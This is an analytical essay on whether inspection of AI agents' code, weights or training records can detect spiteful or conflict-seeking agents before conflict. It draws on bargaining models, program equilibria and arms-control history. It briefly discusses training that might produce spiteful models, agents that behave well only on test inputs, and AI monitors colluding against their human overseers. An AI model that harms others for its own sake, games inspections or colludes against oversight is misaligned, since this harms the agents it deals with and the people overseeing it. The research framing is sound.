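# Inspectability as a way to detect harm-seeking AI agents before conflict

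## What harm-seeking agents are and why bargaining may not stop them

Inspectability is the degree to which others can examine an AI agent's code, weights, internal states or training records. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems mostly hope for more of it, because agents that can inspect one another have fewer reasons to fight by mistake. This reasoning applies to agents that would rather not fight. But an agent could be harm-seeking, meaning that it values another's loss, or fighting itself, for its own sake. The agent it would harm is its target. The question is whether the target would gain from being able to inspect a potential attacker if it must let the attacker inspect it in return.

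Almost nobody has written specifically about using inspection to detect harm-seeking AI agents before conflict. Work on nearby problems points to four different answers: that inspection lets targets spot harm-seekers early and shut them out; that exposure harms a target more than the warning helps it; that harm-seekers will make themselves look benign; and that inspectors can keep most of the benefit by sharing only a verdict. Much of the argument comes from general work on AI conflict, models of how preferences evolve, and arms control.

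### Spite and the taste for conflict

Discussions of harm-seeking agents usually start with *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. The report defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake, not as a means to something else. An agent that punishes a cheat only to deter others is not spiteful, though it can be hard to distinguish from a spiteful agent by observing its behavior.

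Spite comes in three forms. A generally spiteful agent values frustrating others for its own sake, which the Center thinks is rare in humans. A vengeful agent values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. This is very common in humans, and people in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. Group-specific spite targets members of a particular group and has played a large part in historical genocides. Inspection has to account for spite that appears only under some conditions, because a vengeful agent that nobody has yet wronged may have a clean record.

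An agent with a conflict-valuing preference values fighting itself, apart from what the fight wins. This differs from spite, because a spiteful agent would be content to see its target ruined by an accident, while a conflict-valuing agent wants the fight and may not much care who loses. The two preferences affect negotiations in quite different ways.

### How training might produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four routes by which machine learning might select for spite without anyone intending it.

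Spite can be useful as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will bear heavy losses to hurt them, they give in to its demands sooner, so training that rewards success in bargaining can favour agents that are really spiteful. This only works if others can see the spite. In the evolutionary models that the Center draws on, selection does not favour preferences about other players' welfare when nobody can observe them. Inspectability, the proposed means of catching spiteful agents, could therefore also help to produce them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) had already described a version that needs no training pressure: an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with partly observable goals might rewrite those goals to threaten and bargain better.

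Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. When a developer keeps the agent that scores highest relative to its rivals, an agent can win by lowering its rivals' scores. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes the same problem in tournaments that award prizes by rank.

A model could also become harm-seeking by imitating people. Humans often retaliate when it does them no good, and a model that learns from their demonstrations may acquire the motive along with the behaviour. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of whether language models punish unfairness, found that the models gave more weight to emotion than to cost. This is consistent with vengefulness, but also with a model having learned what people say and do when they are angry about unfairness.

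Training can also generalise badly. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to behave badly on one narrow task may also behave badly on unrelated ones, according to Nature Asia's summary, *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* suggests that models learn bundles of correlated traits from text, so training on one trait brings out the others. The group is worried about several traits, including spitefulness and sadism.

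The most relevant experiment produced selfishness, which is milder than spite. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a language model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and then behaved more selfishly in other tasks. A selfish agent will still accept a deal that benefits it. A better test would train models on games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and then look for spite elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk has run such a test, according to its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*, but had not published the results at the time of that review.

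### Why rational agents fight, and why openness might help

Work on AI conflict borrows its basic model from international relations. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments would fight when they could agree in advance on roughly what the war would decide and avoid its losses. In his example, two players must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

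In general, if side A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, then any division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B of the prize is better for both sides than war. These divisions form the bargaining range, whose width is c_A + c_B. The result requires that the prize be divisible and that neither side be risk-seeking.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to agree on a deal within the range. The first is private information. If both players in the example feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 will satisfy both. Talking does not fix this, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength or resolve. The second is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. A rising power can promise to stay moderate once it is strong, but nothing holds it to the promise, so its declining rival may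 prefer to fight now. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to this problem, all involving large, rapid shifts in power.

Readable agents seem able to solve both problems. A side that can read its opponent's resolve doesn't have to guess it, and a promise written into an agent's readable goals is more credible than a spoken one. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series of essays, asks when advanced AI systems would fight anyway. Its essay on causes, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton), describes AGIs that copy themselves and let a counterpart inspect the copies until it understands which commitments are in place.

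Clifton notes several limits to this approach. Early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can read one another. Two agents can also bind themselves to incompatible demands before either has read the other. More credible commitment may make things worse for a while by emboldening agents that make threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also notes that many results on mutual transparency are still theoretical.

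### What harm-seeking does to the bargaining range

Fearon argues that war is inefficient unless states enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good", but he does not explore this exception. Harm-seeking agents fall within or near it. The calculation below, which adds them to his model, is an illustration worked out for this question, not a result from the literature.

Two agents dispute a prize worth 1. The harm-seeker S wins a war with probability p, and fighting destroys value worth c_S to S and c_T to the target T. In a peaceful split, S receives x and T receives 1 − x. T cares only about what it receives itself. It expects 1 − p − c_T from a war, so it prefers peace when x is below p + c_T.

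Suppose S is spiteful, and its utility is its own share minus α times T's share, with each side's war costs counted against its share. Peace gives S a utility of x − α(1 − x). War gives it p − c_S − α(1 − p − c_T). Peace is better for S when

x > p − (c_S − αc_T)/(1 + α).

Subtracting this floor from T's ceiling of p + c_T gives the width of the bargaining range:

(c_S + c_T)/(1 + α).

Now suppose instead that S has no spite but values fighting at v. War gives it p − c_S + v, which is therefore the smallest share it will accept, and the width is

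c_S + c_T − v.

With p at one half and costs of 0.1 on each side, the numbers are these:

| Harm-seeker | Least it accepts | Most the target concedes | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spite (α = 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Spite, α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Spite, α = 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Values fighting, v = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Values fighting, v = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Spite narrows the bargaining range but closes it only as α approaches infinity, unless S is already close to certain of victory. In that case the range can close at a finite α, because S cannot receive more than the whole prize. At p = 0.95 and the same costs, it closes at α = 3. A taste for fighting closes the range when v equals the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2. Between v = 0.1 and v = 0.2, S enjoys war on balance, but T can still buy it off because T will give up part of the prize to avoid its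 own losses. Above 0.2, no deal is acceptable to both sides.

The causes of war that Fearon identified can lead to war more easily when the range is narrow. If the two sides settle on the middle of the range and S has no spite, the deal survives until S's chance of winning rises by more than 0.10. At α = 3, a rise of 0.025 is enough to make S attack. The same margins apply to T's mistakes. If T aims for the middle but underestimates S's chance of winning by three percentage points, an ordinary agent will still accept the deal, but the spiteful one will attack.

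The spite itself can be the private information. Suppose T makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether S is ordinary (α = 0) or spiteful (α = 3). An offer of 0.55 satisfies both types and leaves T with 0.45. An offer of 0.40 leaves T with 0.60 if S is ordinary, but leads to a war worth 0.40 to T if S is spiteful. If fewer than three-quarters of the agents T meets are spiteful, the low offer has the higher expected payoff, so T makes it and fights every spiteful agent it meets.

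If T could read α, that war would not happen. This is the standard argument for openness, and it also applies to spiteful agents. Peace saves 0.20 in material terms, but T gets only 0.05 of that, while the spiteful agent gets 0.15. So detection can be worth much to a target only if the target can use the knowledge for something other than making a better offer.

With the same numbers, S benefits from advertising its spite, because an agent known to be spiteful gets 0.55 where an ordinary one gets 0.40. This is the commitment-device route again, and it gives ordinary agents a reason to fake spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes a related possible drawback of its own programme, which is that AIs that others perceive as less spiteful may get worse deals. The group expects the effect to be small, partly because other agents may lack the information to tell how spiteful an AI is. Inspection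 would supply that information, so that reason weakens as agents become more readable. A harm-seeker has reason to display its spite if its target would respond by conceding more, and to hide it if the target would respond by excluding spiteful agents.

Clifton considers it quite unlikely that an agent would find conflict literally costless and so leave no room for a deal. Such an agent might act purely to minimise another's utility, or prefer punishing forever to accepting anything but its preferred settlement. Clifton places these cases at the far end of a spectrum of conflict-prone preferences and sees the realistic danger in the middle, where such preferences worsen the ordinary causes of war. The algebra supports this for spite, because the bargaining range normally closes only if α is unlimited. But for an agent that values conflict itself, a v of 0.2 can be enough to close the range.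 That is only a fifth of the prize, and the threshold falls as war becomes less costly. The argument that such agents are rare therefore has to rest on how training works, and the evidence on that is thin.

α can at least be estimated roughly. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight language models choose among options that gave points to the model and to a peer. One set of options was (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6), with the model's own points first. Under the utility function above, an agent takes 5 points when α is below one-sixth. Just above that, it takes 4, giving up one point to reduce its peer's score by six. It accepts a loss of 1 to push the peer down to −6 only when α exceeds three-quarters. Across all the tests, some models gave up points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others simply maximised their own score.

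That is spiteful behaviour in the narrow sense, but it is weak evidence of a spiteful motive. The prompts described a scored evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead of or behind its competitor, so a model could reasonably have concluded that its job was to win. The models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also small or early by current standards.

### What there is to inspect

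An inspector who wants to know α or v can examine an agent's code, weights, internal states and training records. Code is the easiest to read, but for agents built on language models it is probably the least informative, because most of what such an agent will do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Internal states, the patterns of activity inside the model as it works on a particular input, can show what the model is representing at that moment, but only for the situations the inspector thinks to try. Training records show whether the conditions for spite were present, such as whether a developer selected agents on relative score or trained them on human acts of revenge, but not whether spite resulted.

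Inspection can be one-sided or mutual. In one-sided inspection, the target examines the other agent and reveals nothing about itself, as when the operator of a platform examines every agent that asks to join. A target would always choose this if it could, at least when inspection takes few resources. But an agent of similar power usually has no reason to agree, so mutual inspection is the more likely bargain. Mutual inspection can expose information that a party needs to keep secret. Clifton gives the example of a party whose private information includes both its military strength and the details of a secret technology. Revealing its strength would help the two sides settle, but revealing the technology would help the other side win. This risk explains the interest in disclosure that is conditional on a promise about how the reader will use what it learns.

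Game theorists study a pure form of mutual inspection in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before moving. Ordinary rational players both defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in this setting a program called FairBot cooperates only if it can establish that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots therefore cooperate with each other, and DefectBot, which always defects, cannot exploit either of them.

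## The case that inspection lets targets identify and isolate harm-seekers

FairBot cooperates with programs it can verify and refuses the rest. In the hopeful view of inspection, targets could treat harm-seeking AI agents the same way. A target that recognised a harm-seeker could withhold trade, access and cooperation from it instead of having to bargain, and go on dealing with everyone else. The strongest version of this argument draws on economics and the theory of programs that read one another.

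### Agents that see types can treat them differently

Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which goes back to work by Güth and Yaari in 1992, to study which motives survive in a population. Preferences guide how each agent plays a game, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A vengeful agent may enjoy feuding, but if feuding leaves it poorer than its neighbours, the next generation will contain fewer vengeful agents. Applying this approach to AI means assuming that developers and operators copy the agents that earn well and retire the others.

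*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) finds that which outcomes are stable depends on whether agents can see one another's preferences. If they can't, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where no player could earn more by changing only its own action. If they can, only efficient outcomes are stable, because a few newcomers can recognise one another and cooperate among themselves while copying the residents the rest of the time.

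The residents in that model can see that a newcomer is different, but they care only about outcomes, so the difference gives them no reason to change their behaviour. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) removed this limitation by letting an agent's preferences depend on its opponent's preferences, which changed the results completely.

They explain why with a prisoner's dilemma. In an illustrative version, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A defector facing a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1. The residents cooperate with one another half the time, at random, and so average 1. Newcomers then arrive, making up 1% of the population. They play the same half-and-half mixture against residents but always cooperate with one another. If the residents don't react, the newcomers average 1.01 and gradually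 take over. If the residents instead defect against anyone who is not a resident, a newcomer's best response is to defect too, which scores 0. Even if they always cooperate with one another, the newcomers then average only 0.02 while the residents average at least 0.99, so the newcomers die out.

The 0 here is the minmax payoff, the most a player can secure when its opponent tries to minimise that player's payoff. Herold and Kuzmics prove that the same defence works in any symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions. Their "fully discriminating" agents play a fixed pattern with their own kind and try to minimise the material payoff of everyone else. If the pattern gives each of them more than the minmax payoff, and agents recognise one another's types often enough, no small group of newcomers can do as well as the discriminating agents, whatever the newcomers' preferences are. Recognition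 does not have to be perfect, but how accurate it must be depends on the game.

A harm-seeker is one such newcomer. Suppose it always defects and the residents always cooperate with one another. If the residents can't recognise it, it earns 3 from each one it meets, and that resident loses 1. If they recognise it, both sides get 0. The detection value (the loss a target avoids because inspection identified the harm-seeker in time) is therefore 1 per meeting. The harm-seeker's payoff also falls by 3, which matters more in the long run because harm-seekers then earn less than the residents and their numbers shrink.

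Two further findings support the case for inspection. First, residents in the prisoner's dilemma only need to see that a newcomer isn't one of them, not work out what is wrong with it. Checking an agent against a known type is probably easier than diagnosing spite in an unfamiliar one. Second, populations that treat everyone alike are unsafe even when they are doing well. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, such a population can slowly fill with agents that behave just like the originals but would be generous to some type that doesn't yet exist. When that type appears, it can exploit them all.

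Unfortunately, the theorem also applies to residents who rarely cooperate. In the example, residents who cooperate only 1% of the time average 0.02, which is above the minmax, so they too can keep out newcomers who would cooperate fully with one another. These residents also meet the definition of group-specific spite, since they want every outsider to do as badly as possible. Herold and Kuzmics remark that hostility to outsiders is a common and unfortunate human trait, but add that residents need not be this extreme, because it is enough for newcomers to end up worse off than residents. Still, nothing in the theory favours the milder version. Visible preferences help whoever is already in the majority, so it matters a great deal whether most agents are benign when their preferences become visible.

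Herold and Kuzmics doubt that players would answer questions about their preferences truthfully if their opponents' future play depended on the answers. Game models with observable preferences therefore usually assume that different types differ in some way they cannot hide, as if they had different genetic codes. AI agents are closer to this than people are, because two AI models with different preferences have different weights, and anyone with access to the weights can confirm that they differ. But identifying either model's preferences from its weights is much harder. Heller and Mohlin have also studied agents that can deceive others about their preferences.

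### Agents that choose partners can sort themselves

Herold and Kuzmics's agents have to play against whomever they meet. Real agents can often choose another partner, and *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) adds this choice to the evolutionary model. Agents pair up to play a game. An outcome is stable if no agent wants to depart from the play agreed with its partner, and no two agents would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Wang and Wu call a type evolutionarily dominant if it earns on average at least as much as any rival type in every stable outcome, whether the rival is rare or common.

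Two obvious candidates, purely selfish agents and agents that care only about the joint total, fail this test. In one of Wang and Wu's games, the best joint result gives one partner 8 and the other 2, but selfish agents can end up with 3 each. Agents that care only about the total reach 10, but they are willing to take the 2 every time, so less generous agents can exploit them.

Two more complicated types pass when everyone's type is visible. "Morally constrained selfish" agents insist on an efficient outcome and, within that limit, want as much as possible for themselves. In the game above, two of them would take turns and average 5 each. "Parochial efficient" agents maximise the joint payoff with their own kind and get no satisfaction from dealing with any other type. Both types can escape a bad match by finding another agent like themselves. The result holds against rivals with any preferences,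 including harm-seekers.

If types are hidden, the parochial type is still dominant but the morally constrained type may not be. Wang and Wu show why with a game in which efficient play pays one partner 4 and the other 2. A morally constrained agent stuck with the 2 would like to leave, find another of its own type and take turns, for an average of 3. But some agents that look the same will always grab the better role, and taking turns with one of those averages only 1. If q is the chance that the new partner is genuine, leaving is worth

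3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

which is better than 2 only if q is above one half. In the example it is lower, so the agent stays where it is and goes on earning less than its partner. A parochial agent in the same position puts no value on its current match, so any chance of meeting its own kind is worth taking.

This gives a better reason to want inspection than Herold and Kuzmics's theorem does. Agents can keep bad partners away even when types are hidden, but the type that is sure to do as well as others is one that shuts out all strangers, including benign ones. When types are visible, agents that will work with anyone who plays efficiently do just as well. Inspection might therefore let a population resist harm-seekers without excluding benign strangers. But it would have to be extremely thorough, because Wang and Wu note that their results for hidden types still hold if some agents' types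 become public, as long as disclosure is incomplete.

The bigger difficulty is that a match in this model requires both partners' consent, but an attack doesn't require the target's. Partner choice protects a target from a treacherous collaborator or a dishonest trading partner, but much less from a harm-seeker that can reach the target anyway, unless exclusion from trade also leaves the harm-seeker too weak to attack. The model also requires every agent to have a partner. Wang and Wu say their analysis extends to agents that stay alone, but only if being alone is worse than the worst possible match, and a target would often rather be alone than matched with a harm-seeker.

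### A program can demand proof

A target may not need to know what another agent wants if it can establish what the agent will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that does this. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is essentially FairBot with a bounded proof search. It cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while DupocBot cooperates. A harm-seeker gains nothing by professing good intentions, and if it provably will cooperate in a given interaction, its motives do the target no harm in that interaction.

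DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, provided that the length limit is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, and the other is waiting for the same proof. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that both searches would run out and both programs would defect. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because a proof of it would cause both programs to cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the programs can find this proof.

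CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots nevertheless defect against each other, because the prediction of defection is self-fulfilling, just as the prediction of cooperation is between two DupocBots. CupodBot's safety also depends on how long a proof it can search for. With a limit of 10 characters, it cannot prove even that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and DefectBot exploits it. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. A target that expects harm-seekers should therefore follow DupocBot's rule and cooperate only if it can prove that the other agent will cooperate.

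But this policy leads DupocBot to exploit some benign agents. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot defects because it cannot prove that CupodBot will cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjectured this result, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved it for a specific proof system. The same thing happens to benign agents whose code is too tangled to analyse. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards agents that cooperate in a way others can easily verify. They leave open the conditions under which a whole population would evolve in that direction.

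Large neural networks are harder to analyse than short programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving things about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. They work instead with programs that run their opponents. The simplest cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. If the opponent does the same, the simulations still come to an end, because each program has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. This works even when nobody can interpret the opponent, and DefectBot can exploit it only with probability ε. But the opponent has to give the target a copy of itself to run, which exposes it almost completely.

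### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues also studied agents that can only partly see one another. Each program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. The adapted DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the candidates it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold the researchers call its caution. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

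Eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, DefectBot and the unconditional CooperateBot, played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the example above. In simulated populations, programs that earned more became more common. At full transparency, every population ended in full cooperation, and DefectBot disappeared. DupocBot was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and in each one, every player chose it at least one time in nine.

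With partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly at a threshold. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, and every simulated population reached full cooperation when it was 0.48. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when the signals reflected how programs behave and 0.07 when they reflected how similar the programs' source code was. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency.

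These numbers suggest that fairly shallow inspection could support cooperation for targets that can tolerate some doubt. But the adapted DupocBot, unlike the original, has no guarantee against exploitation, because the signal can be misleading. A target that expects rare but devastating attacks would want its caution close to 1, where the required transparency is highest.

The kind of information the signal reveals matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. They give the example of an agent that others can observe only on a set of test inputs, which leaves it free to do anything on all other inputs. An inspector could learn a lot about this agent, including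 who built it and how large it is, without being any safer.

None of the eight programs in these experiments is a harm-seeker, because they have no preferences, though DefectBot acts as a harm-seeker might. Some of the match-ups also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and the results above are based on one assumption about its answer. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation at full transparency, and partial transparency no longer produces a single clean threshold.

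The simulations also point to a weakness in the defence. In most runs at full transparency, DupocBot ended up sharing the population with CooperateBot and another cooperative program. All three earn the same once the defectors have gone, so nothing keeps DupocBot common, and CooperateBot does nothing to keep defectors out. In a population of just DupocBots and CooperateBots, a DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each DupocBot, while the residents earn 2. It can therefore invade once fewer than a third of the residents are DupocBots. If inspection takes any effort, agents that skip it will do slightly better while there are no defectors, and the share of DupocBots will drift down towards that threshold.

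Duclaux and colleagues regard the cooperation in their experiments as a danger, because their prisoner's dilemma models AI agents that are supposed to check one another on behalf of humans, and mutual cooperation represents collusion. Transparency that helps benign agents shut out a harm-seeker could also help any agents coordinate against their overseers.

### What a refusal reveals

A harm-seeker could refuse inspection, but its refusal may be evidence against it. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) applies this argument, known as unravelling, to companies deciding whether to publish information. The company with the best news publishes it. The audience then knows that the silent companies do not have the best news, so the company with the second-best news publishes too, and so on.

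For AI agents, the argument might go as follows. A platform admits equal numbers of three types of agent and gives each agent access in proportion to the value it expects from that agent. Benign agents are worth 10 to the platform, mildly vengeful ones 6 and spiteful ones 0. If no agent accepts inspection, the platform can't tell them apart, so each gets the average, about 5.3. Benign agents therefore accept inspection to get 10. The agents that still refuse are now worth 3 on average, so the vengeful ones accept inspection to get 6. Only spiteful agents still refuse, and the platform can exclude them without inspecting them.

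This result is attractive because the platform doesn't have to force anyone to accept inspection, but it depends on several conditions. Inspection must be reliable and place no burden on the inspected agent. Every agent must be able to accept it, and the platform must know this. The platform must also draw the right conclusion from a refusal, and people often seem not to. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) describes a field experiment with 12,301 job applications that varied the information given about the applicant's degree class, and the results did not support the theory. However, a busy employer may just overlook a missing line on a CV, and it would be easy to build an AI target that never overlooks a refusal.

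Agents also need to know what the inspector is looking for. As the title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog piece suggests, silence can be the safest choice when the audience's preferences are uncertain. A benign agent might well be uncertain, since the inspector could itself be a harm-seeker looking for weaknesses. And if the target would concede more to spiteful agents, they would open themselves to inspection before benign ones.

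The condition most likely to fail is that inspection does not harm the agent being inspected. Suppose inspection lowers each agent's payoff by 4, because others can use what they learn against it. Benign agents still accept inspection, for a net payoff of 6. But a vengeful agent now refuses, because it would get only 2 by accepting and gets 3 by refusing alongside the spiteful agents. The platform can then no longer tell vengeful agents from spiteful ones. If inspection lowers the payoff by 8, benign agents refuse too, and the platform learns nothing from a refusal.

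When harm-seekers are rare, most agents that refuse inspection may be benign, even if few benign agents have something to protect. Suppose that 1 agent in 100 is a harm-seeker and always refuses, while 10% of benign agents refuse because they hold secrets they must protect. Among 1,000 agents, 10 harm-seekers and 99 benign agents refuse. An agent that refuses is about nine times as likely as the average agent to be a harm-seeker, which is a good reason to look at it more closely. But a target that excluded every agent that refused would turn away about ten benign agents for each harm-seeker, and attacking them would be far worse than excluding them.

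## The case that exposure costs the target more than detection is worth

Benign agents may refuse inspection to protect their secrets, and a target can have the same reason to refuse when inspection is mutual. A sceptic can argue that what a harm-seeker learns about the target will usually hurt the target more than the warning helps it. The best-developed version of this argument comes from research on arms control between states that want security, territory or influence. Applying it to agents that value harm for its own sake requires some changes, most of which strengthen the argument.

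### Transparent enough and safe enough

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle much like Fearon's. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could save the money by agreeing in advance on the settlement that an arms race would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do.

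In Coe and Vaynman's model, side A monitors side B, which could arm. In each period, A either attacks (or starts an arms race) or offers B a settlement. B decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to spend k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. A always sees a successful attempt and notices a failed one with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. But opening up can improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, because inspectors may learn where B is weak.

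In an arms control deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. B must expect to lose more by cheating than it gains. Apart from a discount on future payoffs, this condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and the most A can use to reward B for complying. G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is the chance that cheating ends the deal, multiplied by what B would then lose. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. Detection need not be certain, only likely enough that B expects cheating to leave it worse off.

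A settlement must also meet a security requirement, which is that A must not prefer to exploit what it learns. No settlement can satisfy both sides if what A could get by attacking B while B is open to inspection, plus what B could get by refusing inspection and arming, exceeds the total value of peace.

The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring and the security requirement sets a maximum. Suppose B will comply only if inspectors would catch at least 60% of its attempts to arm, but any inspection that catches more than 40% reveals so much that A would rather attack. Then no level of inspection works. If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some imperfect level of inspection would always work.

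In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to a case where both sides can arm and monitor. This case is closer to mutual inspection between AI agents. If the trade-off is too severe for either side, there is no deal. A target with a lot to hide can therefore make mutual inspection unworkable even if the other side has nothing to fear from inspection.

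The appendix also complicates the idea that refusing inspection is a sign of guilt. Without a deal, A already knows that B will try to arm, so B stays closed to inspection only to protect its prospects in a fight, not to hide its intentions.

The model favours the sceptics by assuming that exposure never helps the side that opens up, because a state with helpful information would have published it anyway. An AI agent might not have that option, since proving that it is hard to attack could require opening its weights. A strong target might then deter some rivals by being inspected, though this benefit would be smallest against an agent that values the fight itself.

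### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was helping his domestic opponents at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. An inspection thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have shown how to get past Saddam's guards. Senior American officials concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, when it was protecting Saddam's security. This misreading contributed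 to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections because they would have shown how poorly prepared it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a level acceptable only while other countries didn't know about it. The Allies had successfully used intrusive inspection in Germany, but Germany had lost a war and had little choice.

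The Cold War case shows that better inspection design can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round of talks, the Americans asked for access to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides then signed the treaty.

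These histories can be read in other ways. Coe and Vaynman say that without the trade-off the United States could have satisfied itself about Iraq's weapons and avoided the war. That is hard to be sure of, because it was also trying to bring down the Iraqi government. The interwar comparison is more convincing, because the same governments in the same period accepted limits on what outsiders could already see and rejected limits that would have required letting outsiders in to inspect.

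### Why inspecting AI reveals more than it needs to

How much an inspection gives away depends on two properties of the technology being inspected. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use of the technology from a permitted one, and integration is how widely the technology is used for other things. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains their effect with Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison between missiles in fixed silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, immobile and easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, they see much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

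Daley places the computing clusters that train AI models somewhere in between. They are big industrial sites that draw a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

An AI agent's motives are probably harder to isolate than anything in a fermentation plant. If the agent is spiteful, the spite is somewhere in the same weights as its knowledge, bargaining strategy and weaknesses. An inspector with a copy of those weights could run the agent thousands of times to find the worst offer it would accept, or an input that makes it malfunction. A benign target that hands over its weights to prove it is benign also gives the inspector all of this information.

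Better tools can expose more about the target, even if they need less data to check compliance. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warned that technologies that improve monitoring do not always make agreements easier, because the same information can give the monitor a military advantage. Daley develops this into a feedback loop, using an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. Records of how each side uses its chips would help show whether it was complying. With better analysis, the same records could also show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its hardware is. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and publications, they could suggest when its next model is due.

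A technically better monitor can leave less room for agreement, because each side also has to consider what future systems might find in the data it hands over today. Each side therefore hands over less, and the other becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more intrusive monitoring.

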